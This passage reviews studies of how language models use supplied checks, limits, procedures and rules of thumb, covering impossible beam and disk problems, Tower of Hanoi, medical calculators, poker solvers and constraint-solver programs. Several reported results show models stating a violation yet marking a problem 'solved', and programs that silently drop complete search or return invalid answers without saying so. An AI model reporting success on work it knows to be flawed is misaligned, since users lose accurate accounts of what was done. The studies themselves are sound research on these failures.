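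Reasoning helped less consistently on tasks without such a rule. When the models had to write tests that accept every correct program, reasoning cut Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

### Beams and disks at known distances from failure

In all these experiments, the model is told to make the check. In practical work, a check is often an unrequested step in a longer job. For example, an engineer who asks for the stresses in a beam expects to be told if the beam would collapse before reaching them.

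In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each pair with one possible and one impossible version. Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected problem, and still marked the original as "solved".

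That study had two weaknesses. Nobody knew how far each problem lay from the limit, so a miss could have come from imprecise arithmetic. In the beam and disk problems, the stated load or speed alone also separated possible from impossible versions, scoring 0.94 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yang and Wang addressed both weaknesses in a second study, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), using 12 models and 4,860 calls.

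One family of problems concerns a steel beam on three supports. As the load grows, the steel yields at one point after another, and each of these points then turns like a hinge. With enough hinges the beam collapses. The other family concerns a turbine disk that bursts when all its material has yielded. The *margin* measures how far a problem is from the limit:

m = d / c − 1,

where d is the load or speed stated in the problem and c is the limit. A negative margin means the problem is possible and a positive one that it is impossible. One beam has a stated load factor of 2.211 and a limit of 1.701, so m = 2.211/1.701 − 1 = 0.30, or 30% beyond collapse. By the same formula, the account with 7 returned payments out of 200 is 17% over its limit.

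Two programs with different algorithms computed every limit. For a beam, any pattern of hinges that lets it collapse gives an upper bound on the load it can bear, and any safe distribution of internal forces gives a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, they prove the limit, as a dual certificate does. In the main set, margins above and below the limit ranged from 0.3% to 30% for beams and from 0.3% to 6% for disks. The stated load or speed now predicted almost nothing, with scores between 0.48 and 0.57.

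Each beam problem has four questions. Three have answers whatever the stated load. The fourth is what bending moment remains at the middle support after the beam is loaded to the stated factor and then unloaded. This value doesn't exist if the stated load is beyond collapse. The model ends its reply with one status for the whole problem, "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt contains no request for the collapse load and no warning that some problems are impossible.

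In separate calls, Yang and Wang asked only for the limit. A model passed one of these *probes* if its error was less than half the margin of the problem the probe came from.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid beams solved (of 20) | Valid disks solved (of 18) | False alarms (of 38) | Probes passed (of 10) | No answer (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
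| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
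| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 17 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The best models had no trouble rejecting the impossible beams. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol also rejected every problem in a finer set with margins down to 0.01%, and GPT-6-Astra missed one. Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams, although it passed all ten probes and solved every valid beam. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about the same. All three accepted beams that were 10% or 30% beyond collapse. The largest typical error in any model's probes was 0.014%, about 1/700 of a 10% violation.

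GPT-6-Luna's results show why rejections should be read together with false alarms. It rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, but it also wrongly rejected 18 of the 38 valid problems and solved only 2 of the valid beams. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 3 out of 20 is misleadingly low, because 15 of its 17 misses were calls that ended without an answer.

### Stating the violation and reporting "solved"

Imprecise arithmetic doesn't explain Opus 5's misses, but the prompts were ambiguous in two ways. First, they didn't specify whether the data were exact. If the numbers are rounded, every impossible beam at a margin of 3% or less might be possible, though those at 10% and above stayed impossible in every rounding test. Second, the prompts left out a rule about the middle support, where a weaker and a stronger piece of steel meet. Standard theory uses the weaker piece, but using the stronger one makes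 all but six of the impossible beams possible.

Yang and Wang therefore reran the beams with both points stated. Opus 5 rejected an impossible beam in 5 of 20 replies, compared with none of 20 when they ran the original text at the same time. In 13 of the other 15 replies, it accepted the beam even though it wrote that the load was beyond collapse. The ambiguity explains at most some of the misses.

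In the main set, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 74 impossible problems as if they were possible. In 27 of these replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation or wrote down a limit below the stated value. In 29 it worked with changed assumptions, such as the stronger steel. The remaining 18 contain no sign of a check. The researchers classified the replies with a text-matching rule. A second model agreed with the rule on 83 of 94 sampled replies, but on only 32 of 38 for stated violations, just short of the standard the researchers had set. No human checked the rule's classifications or the second model's.

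These replies show that a model does not always act on its own check. For the 30% beam, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but then gave the moment for a beam at the point of collapse and reported "solved". GPT-4 similarly calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then rejected it.

The single status is a possible explanation, because a model that answers "cannot solve" has to withhold three valid answers along with the impossible one. When the researchers told Opus 5 to decline if *any* quantity had no valid value, it rejected 10 of 20 beams instead of 3. With a separate status for each answer, it rejected 14. But if having to withhold valid answers discouraged rejection, adding more answerable questions should lead to fewer rejections. On new beams, Opus 5's rejections rose instead, from 14 of 20 when the prompt requested only the impossible value to 18 of 20 when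 it also requested three valid ones.

A penalty for wrong answers also changed the results. In one version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 9, and "cannot solve" earned 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Under this rule, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of 5, with no false alarms, but Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 valid beams. The prompt both raises the penalty for errors and reminds the model that it may decline, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

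Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 a tool for running Python and found no detectable change in how often the models rejected impossible problems. In 22 of the 28 replies in which Opus 5 accepted an impossible problem, its own program had printed a limit below the stated value.

### Supplying the limit

In a follow-up, Yang and Wang made 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible, and stated all the assumptions. They tested three models whose earlier results left room for improvement: Opus 5 on both families, Gemini 3.8 Flash on beams, and GPT-6-Luna on disks.

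Some prompts included a neutral note about formatting. Others had a *reference sheet* of about the same length, which gave the limit to seven significant figures and whether the stated value was above or below it. For one beam, the sheet gave a collapse factor of 2.387946 and listed the stated factor, 2.39033, as "above" it. Sheets for possible problems had the word "below". The researchers paired both the note and the sheet with each answer format, one status for the whole reply or one for each answer, to make four prompts. A fifth prompt had no note or sheet and replaced all the questions with one about whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed without failing.

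Each cell gives the impossible problems rejected out of 20, then the false alarms out of 20.

| Prompt | Opus 5, beams | Opus 5, disks | Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | GPT-6-Luna, disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note, one status | 8 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 15 / 10 |
| Note, status per answer | 12 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 11 / 13 |
| Sheet, one status | 19 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 12 |
| Sheet, status per answer | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 13 |
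| Feasibility question only | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 14 / 0 |

With the sheet, the models rejected 79 of 80 impossible problems under one status and 80 of 80 under separate statuses. With the note, they rejected 42 and 39, respectively. Separate statuses had helped Opus 5 on the original beams but made no consistent difference here.

In the payment example, a gain from supplying the return rate suggested that the model had been making mistakes in the counting or the division. That inference doesn't hold for Opus 5 or Gemini, because both answered the feasibility question perfectly on the same designs, which required working out which side of the limit the problem was on. Opus 5 rejected none of the ten beams at 0.03% or 0.1% beyond collapse under one status with the note, but it rejected all ten when asked only about feasibility. The sheet therefore changed what these models reported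 even though they could already work out the information it supplied. However, the feasibility question was a separate call, so it can't show what a model had detected while writing a full answer.

Missing answers explain part of Gemini's improvement. It gave no answer in 6 or 7 of the 40 calls with each version of the note, and those counted as misses when the beam was impossible. When the researchers graded whatever usable text was left, Gemini rejected 9 of 20 rather than 8, so most of the improvement remains.

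GPT-6-Luna's results are harder to interpret. With the sheet, it rejected every impossible disk, but it also rejected 12 or 13 of the 20 possible ones, even though their sheets had the word "below". In its full answers, it had solved at most 3 of the possible disks under any prompt, and in the versions with the note, it gave the difficulty of the calculation as one of its reasons for declining. "Cannot solve" can mean that a problem is impossible or that the model is unable to solve it. The feasibility question removed this ambiguity, and the model no longer rejected possible disks.

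### A number and a word

The reference sheet provides both a number to compare and a verdict to read, two levels of help that the payment table kept separate. Yang and Wang acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish a model that applies the mechanics from one that follows the written verdict. The sheet may also help just by drawing attention to the limit, which the formatting note doesn't do.

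There are a few signs that a number alone might not have been enough. In another version of the original beam problems, the researchers also asked for the collapse load. For one beam with a stated load factor of 1.511, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly gave the collapse factor as 1.162 and then reported the problem as "solved". The limits that Opus 5 printed with Python had just as little effect on the status it reported. But in these cases the models had produced the number themselves, and the beam problems did not state the rule about the middle support. The direct test would be to give a model a sheet that states the limit without a verdict.

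## Supplied procedures: being given the steps and carrying them out

A supplied procedure leaves more for the model to do than a supplied limit does. To solve a problem step by step without help, a model has to know a procedure, choose it for the right case, and carry it out without error. For example, it might not know how to calculate a return rate, it might know how but apply the 0.5% limit for unauthorised debits to another kind of return, or it might follow the right steps but miscount by one. Stating the procedure in the prompt prevents the first two mistakes, but not the miscount.

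### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step of a procedure right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A model that reads each payment record correctly 99.9% of the time will read all 200 correctly only 82% of the time.

The standard test case is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The last three columns give the chance of a flawless solution at three levels of reliability per move.

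| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model whose accuracy per move rose from 99.9% to 99.99% would go from usually failing at ten disks to usually succeeding. The model would only be making fewer errors, though it might look as if it had learned to solve the puzzle.

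### The algorithm in the prompt

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles at increasing sizes, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), and the researchers took 25 samples at each size. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, failures began at around eight disks. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

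Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and one about swapping two rows of checkers. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same point. They found this surprising, because devising a solution should take far more computation than following one. They concluded that the models have limited ability to follow logical steps.

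But the result is surprising only if the models didn't already know the algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise. Giving its solution to a model that already knows it is like giving o4-mini a list of legal chess moves that it could mostly work out. The experiment is good evidence that execution was the obstacle, but it doesn't show what a supplied procedure would do for a model that doesn't already know it.

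### Output length, programs and shorter requests

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objects that the test measured how much the models were willing to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens fits the full solution for up to 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, where the list of moves would take only about 5,000 tokens, so the budget can't explain those failures. Lawsen suggests instead that the models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain incomplete lists, but not lists that contain a wrong move.

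Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This request changes the task because the model only has to state the procedure, and a computer carries it out. The result confirms that the models knew the algorithm, but it doesn't show how well they could follow it themselves.

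Another objection is that Shojaee and colleagues included unsolvable versions of a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with solvable versions only. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

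Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output length explained the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. In ten trials per size, it still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on, often moving back and forth endlessly.

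Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further by having the models make one move at a time through a tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each legal one, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain. But the loops suggest that the models could recite a solution from the start but couldn't tell from the middle which move came next, which is a different problem from slipping in an otherwise correct execution.

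All these models date from 2025, so the experiments don't show where current models would fail. In the beam and disk experiments, most of the 2026 models passed all ten probes of a long calculation, which suggests that the limit is now higher.

### A formula for accumulated errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that such collapses come from many small errors and not from a failure of reasoning. They asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution and gave the disks random labels so that a memorised answer would be useless. The prompt gave a rule for finding the disk to move at each step. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk's rank by size, starting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest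 disk moves. Another rule gives the peg it goes to, so the model doesn't have to search or plan.

Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. But the simple formula pⁿ did not fit the data well, and Raju and Netrapalli derived another one. They imagine an ideal network that never makes a mistake, and treat the real one as a copy with slightly wrong settings. At each step, the internal results of the two differ a little, and the output goes wrong when the difference exceeds a threshold τ. The difference can point in q directions, roughly the number of wrong outputs that could plausibly compete with the right one. In each direction, the largest difference during a task follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ²c². The variance grows with c², and not just with c, because the same wrong settings act at every step and their effects can add up instead of cancelling out. The accuracy a is the probability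 that the largest difference stays below τ:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qσ²/τ².

Here γ(s, y) is the integral of t^(s−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The product rc² is the average squared size of the largest difference, divided by the squared threshold. Errors are rare while rc² is well below 1, but soon occur in most cases once it passes 1.

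For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, the best fit was r = 0.000075 and q = 3.0. The table compares the resulting curve with one that assumes independent errors at a constant rate, with the rate chosen so that both curves give the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Formula of Raju and Netrapalli | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |

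So accuracy can stay nearly perfect for a while and then drop steeply without any change in how the model works. A sudden collapse does not by itself show that reasoning has broken down. The fitted curves fall to 50% accuracy at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37 for DeepSeek R1.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of the tasks. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors followed no regular pattern. The researchers suspected that the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer. When they prescribed a digit-by-digit method and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted. Here the supplied procedure determined which method the model used, even though the model could surely add without it.

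A good fit is weaker evidence for the explanation behind the formula. Letting the variance grow with c instead of c² fits about as well overall, so we can't tell from the data whether the errors reinforce each other. Raju and Netrapalli also don't observe the internal errors directly. The results with short requests are hard for them to explain too. The curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts almost no errors for ten moves at a time, yet Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same model fail at eight disks when it gave its moves a few at a time. Perhaps the results differ because Raju and Netrapalli supplied a rule for every move. A model may follow such a rule well over a short stretch and still be unable to work out the next move without it.

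If slips cause the failures, a procedure with easier steps should help, even when the model already has a correct one. Raju and Netrapalli tested this by having models multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. One prompt told the model to use the school method, multiplying by each digit and adding the results. Another told it to treat each number as a polynomial, so that every digit carried a label for its place. Both procedures are correct for every input, but the polynomial one is much easier for a language model to carry out. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, fitted accuracy falls to 50% at about 8 digits using the school method and 17 using the labels. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro falls to 50% at about 12 digits using the school method.

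### Three kinds of error in medical calculation

The models mostly knew the procedure for the puzzles, but in medicine they often don't. Doctors use calculators for quantities such as kidney function or the risk of a blood clot, and each calculator has its own equation or scoring rules. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 patient notes for 55 of these calculators. For each note, the model must recall the right formula, find the values it needs in the text, and do the arithmetic.

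Khandekar and colleagues sorted wrong answers by the first mistake in each. In a *knowledge error*, the model uses a wrong formula or rule. In an *extraction error*, it takes a wrong value from the note. In a *computation error*, it gets the arithmetic wrong, as when GPT-4 correctly wrote a patient's LDL cholesterol as 215 − 10 − 385/5 but gave the result as 142 instead of 128.

When the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator, showing the formula and how to apply it, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 50.9%. Knowledge errors fell from 35% of all cases to 20% and extraction errors from 19% to 13%, but computation errors rose from 8% to 16%.

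Part of that increase comes from how errors are counted. A case with a wrong formula counts as a knowledge error even if the arithmetic is wrong too, so arithmetic mistakes that previously went uncounted are counted once the formula is right. But computation errors also became more common among the cases in which GPT-4 made no mistake before the arithmetic, rising from about 17% to 24%. The formulas it had not known may have been harder to calculate.

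### Which help removes which error

The original benchmark accepts most numerical answers within 5% of the correct value, even if the steps are wrong. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty cases and scored the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, counting an answer as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, partly because the new scoring allowed much less rounding error. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed with medical experts on 78% to 98% of judgements, depending on the step.

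They also counted the errors of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, with different kinds of help. One answer can contain several errors.

| Help supplied | Formula errors | Extraction errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 757 | 301 | 426 |
| Worked example | 295 | 194 | 455 |
| Formula looked up | 211 | 213 | 318 |
| Code execution | 776 | 416 | 91 |
| Formula and code | 170 | 237 | 74 |

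Looking up the formula removed most of the formula errors, and running code removed most of the arithmetic errors. Code alone did not reduce formula errors, because running a wrong equation does not correct it. A Python tool also did not help models that reported impossible beams as "solved", because their mistake was not in the arithmetic. No kind of help removed more than about a third of the extraction errors.

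In another test, whose figures match those for GPT-4o-mini, the model reached 64.7% accuracy with both the formula and code, 53.1% without code, and 25.6% without the formula. It evidently lacked the formula more often than it got the arithmetic wrong, unlike the models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments.

The most detailed procedure did not always help most. On calculators that add up points for symptoms and risk factors, GPT-4o scored 62.2% with a worked example and 51.0% with the formula and code. On equations, it scored 54.2% with the example and 64.4% with the formula and code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the example also shows how to translate a patient note into points, which the model must work out itself when given only the rule.

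### Calculators written as programs

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided the work further. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of the 55 calculators in advance, using rules found on the web. The researchers tested each program on eight known cases and let GPT-5.5 repair it up to four times. For each patient, a small model, Qwen3-8B, only extracted the values, and the program did the calculation.

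This system answered 86.7% of the 1,100 cases correctly in a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. Qwen3-8B alone scored 62.7% with a worked example and 69.5% after training on the task. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2024, because audits found many wrong or unanswerable cases in the original benchmark. A general model may need less of this support. Zhong and colleagues cite 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it could run Python, and they don't treat the 0.5-point difference between the two systems as meaningful.

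Even GPT-5.5 did not know all the procedures well enough to program them reliably from memory. Given the correct input values, the programs it wrote from memory produced the right answer in 74.5% of cases. With the rules from the web and the repairs, the figure was 94.9%. Much of the improvement may come from the repairs, which also adapted the programs to the answer format the benchmark expects.

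The system still made 146 errors, 80 from extraction and 66 from the programs. In one extraction error, a patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug against high cholesterol, but the model didn't count high cholesterol as a risk factor, so the final score was 4 instead of 5. In one program error, the code searched a drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, the code treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and converted the dose incorrectly. Programs avoid random slips, but a mistake in a program's rules recurs for every patient it applies to.

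Small errors also add up in extraction. Qwen3-8B found 97.5% of the required values, and a calculator needs about six on average. If errors were independent, about 14% of patients would have at least one wrong value. Extraction errors made the final answer wrong in 7% of cases, probably because errors cluster in difficult notes and some wrong values don't change the result.

### Poker with a solver

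The tool does the arithmetic in medical calculation, but in poker it can make the decision. Good play depends on quantities that are hard to work out at the table, such as a hand's *equity*, its expected share of the pot if the remaining cards were dealt without further betting. A program called a *solver* can approximate a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

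Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, had language models play 100 games against several programs in two simplified forms of two-player poker, Leduc Hold'em and the larger Limit Texas Hold'em. Against the equilibrium programs, GPT-4o lost 8 chips in Leduc and 167 in Limit Texas Hold'em. Its explanations often relied on rules of thumb and contained factual errors. For example, it dismissed a king and a ten as weak, although the hand had about 60% equity. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, reasoned that it should fold and then raised, which is the same knowing-doing gap found in the bandit experiments.

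The researchers first tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B to reason like a professional. They trained it on about 5,000 expert explanations, then rewarded it based on a solver's evaluation of each move. This is close to supplying a procedure, but through training instead of the prompt. In Leduc Hold'em, its losses to the equilibrium program fell from 68.5 chips to 34. A language model also rated its reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. The rating for game-theoretic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, but the rating for factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The model had learned the form of expert reasoning but could not calculate the numbers that reasoning requires.

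Dai and colleagues then trained the same model to call a tool that returns equities, the opponent's likely hands and the solver's recommended action. It now lost 3 chips to the equilibrium program in Leduc Hold'em and 5 in Limit Texas Hold'em, where it had lost 101 without training. A player who copied an equilibrium strategy would break even on average, so the model was playing almost as well as the solver. But it could have done that by copying the recommended action, so the results don't show how much the equities helped.

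The ratings of its explanations also became nearly perfect, including for factual accuracy. The correct equities in the explanations came from the solver, so a model can get a high accuracy rating by repeating numbers it could not have calculated.

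## Rules of thumb: when advice replaces a complete method

A model that follows a correct procedure and makes no mistakes will get the right answer. A rule of thumb takes less work, but the model can follow it perfectly and still be wrong.

Psychologists have emphasised different sides of this exchange. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three heuristics that people use to estimate probabilities and quantities, and found them economical and usually effective but prone to systematic errors. They compare them to judging distance by how sharp an object looks, which leads people to overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who discuss the three-question tree for heart attack patients, stress that a simple rule can do as well as an elaborate method, or better, in an environment that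 suits it. The two views are compatible, since poor visibility is an environment that doesn't suit the rule about sharpness.

### Nearest item first

Suppose a worker stands at position 0 in a warehouse aisle and has to collect three items with as little walking as possible. Negative positions are to the left, and the worker doesn't have to come back. A natural rule is to always walk to the nearest remaining item.

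| Items at | Route under the rule | Its length | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −2, 3, 5 | −2, 3, 5 | 9 | 9 |
| −4, 1, 3 | 1, 3, −4 | 10 | 10 |
| −3, 2, 9 | 2, −3, 9 | 19 | 15 |

In the last case, a worker following the rule goes right to 2, back to −3, and then to 9. Going left first would save 4.

A complete search compares all six possible orders and finds the route of length 15. A program that also uses the rule may or may not find that route, depending on how it uses the rule. If it takes the rule's route as a *starting guess*, it begins with a route of length 19 and looks for a shorter one. It can drop any partial route that has already reached 19, such as going to 9 and then to −3, which has length 21, and it still finds the route of length 15.

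If the program turns the rule's first step into a *constraint*, so that every route must begin with the item at 2, only two orders remain, with lengths 19 and 21. The program checks both and reports 19 as the best, even though the constraint has excluded the best route.

A correct fact can cause a similar failure. Any route must cover the distance of 12 between the outermost items, so 12 is a valid lower bound. A program that assumes the best route has length 12, and so searches only for routes of that length, will conclude that the problem has no solution.

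Let S be the set of valid solutions and C the set of those that also meet an added condition. The shortest solution in C is as short as the shortest in S if C contains one of S's shortest solutions, and longer otherwise. A constraint replaces S with C, while a starting guess leaves S unchanged.

### The Heuristic Trap study

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, studied the effects of prompts that encourage models to use heuristics. The models wrote programs rather than solving problems directly, and each program had to solve many cases of the same problem. The 100 problems included scheduling bus drivers, filling in picture puzzles and placing chess pieces. For 58 of them, any solution that obeys the constraints is enough, while the other 42 require the best one. The researchers assembled 4,577 cases and scored the 2,565 that a reference solver could settle within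 256 seconds, the same time limit as for the models' programs.

GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote three kinds of program. In the first, written in plain Python, the model had to write the search itself. In the second, the Python program only described the variables and constraints, and a solver called CP-SAT did the searching. The third also used CP-SAT, but the model described the problem in MiniZinc, a language made for this purpose. Given enough time, CP-SAT finds the best solution to the problem it receives and proves that no better one exists.

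The baseline prompt for the Python programs asked for a correct solver and gave no advice on method. The heuristic prompt told the model to use heuristics whenever possible, avoid naive exhaustive search as the main approach, and consider techniques such as pruning, random restarts and tight bounds. The milder MiniZinc version asked for efficiency as well as correctness. None of the prompts supplied a rule for a particular problem, so the models had to come up with their own.

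Each cell shows the percentage of cases solved correctly with the baseline prompt and then with the heuristic prompt.

| Program | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 29.1 → 29.5 | 63.4 → 63.0 | 60.6 → 64.0 |
| Python with CP-SAT | 43.9 → 36.5 | 70.2 → 71.1 | 71.6 → 72.2 |
| MiniZinc with CP-SAT | 30.0 → 26.9 | 52.2 → 54.1 | 54.4 → 50.8 |

For the two stronger models, the advice made little difference overall. DeepSeek lost 7.4 points with Python and CP-SAT, and the share of its returned answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. The programs did not become much faster either. In both Python versions, the median speed-up was about zero, and 40% to 63% of the cases that a model solved under both prompts took longer with the heuristic prompt. But there were very large changes on individual problems.

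### Two constraints with opposite results

One problem asks for a closed knight's tour, in which a chess knight visits every square once and returns to its starting square. Warnsdorff's rule, a well-known rule of thumb, is to move to the square with the fewest onward moves. With the heuristic prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that used this rule, with several restarts, to find a tour and then forced CP-SAT to return that tour. The share of cases it solved rose from 0.067 to 0.567.

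The tour found by the rule was given to CP-SAT as a constraint rather than a starting guess, which could easily have gone wrong. It was safe here because any closed tour is a correct answer, so CP-SAT only had to confirm the one it was given. If the problem had asked for the best tour, the same constraint would have excluded every tour except the first one found.

The bus driver scheduling problem gave the opposite result. The task is to cover all the work with as few shifts as possible, and the input includes a lower bound on that number. GPT-5.3-Codex's baseline program started from the bound and minimised the number of shifts. Its heuristic program set the number equal to the bound, which a comment called the known optimum, and did no minimisation. Most cases need more shifts than the bound, so the program could not solve them, and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.083. This is the same mistake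 as looking for a route of length 12 in the aisle example.

Neither example compares a guess with a constraint directly. CP-SAT has a command for guesses, which suggests values that the solver can abandon. Wang and colleagues found that 19.5% of the CP-SAT programs in Python used a precomputed candidate solution, either as a guess or as a constraint, and that accuracy on these problems rose slightly on average for all three models. They attribute the lack of harm mainly to the guesses, but report the two uses together. The case for guesses therefore depends more on how the search works than on a measured difference. A poor guess can still slow the search until it runs out of time.

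Bounds that the models made up had mixed effects. Programs with an unproven "tight" bound scored 2.8 points higher on average for GPT-5.3-Codex and 6.7 points lower for DeepSeek. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex's bounds were usually provable, while DeepSeek's were more often wishful.

### When a complete search disappears

Plain Python programs have no solver to correct a bad heuristic. Wang and colleagues found signs of what they call *silent loss of completeness* in 16.2% of the plain Python programs written with the heuristic prompt. These programs either replaced an exhaustive method with random restarts, local improvements or a cap on the number of steps, or added such shortcuts where the baseline program had none. The figure is an estimate, because a script identified the programs by patterns in their code, and it doesn't measure how many gave wrong answers.

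An incomplete search can be the better choice under a time limit, because it may find a solution to a large case that an exhaustive search would not reach in time. Gemini's affected programs gained 5.5 points on average, while DeepSeek's lost 3.7. The danger is that the output doesn't show whether the search was complete.

One problem asks for a grid of numbers whose lines all have different sums, with no gaps between the sums. GPT-5.3-Codex's baseline program tried every arrangement for small grids and made random swaps for larger ones. Its heuristic program dropped the exhaustive search and aimed 85% of the swaps at cells in lines with bad sums. Accuracy fell from 0.826 to 0.087. A program that keeps repairing the most obvious fault can get stuck in an arrangement that no single swap improves.

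Even without the advice, GPT-5.3-Codex limited the search in its program for a problem about packing squares into a larger square. When this baseline program reached the limit, it placed all the squares in the same corner and returned that as its answer.

Extra constraints can also lower accuracy without excluding any solution. For a puzzle about connecting pairs of points with paths, GPT-5.3-Codex added constraints that were supposed to follow from the existing ones and so speed up the search. Its MiniZinc program grew from 40 lines to 156, and accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00. In four of six cases, CP-SAT could not load the problem in time.

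### Planning hints that only change the order of search

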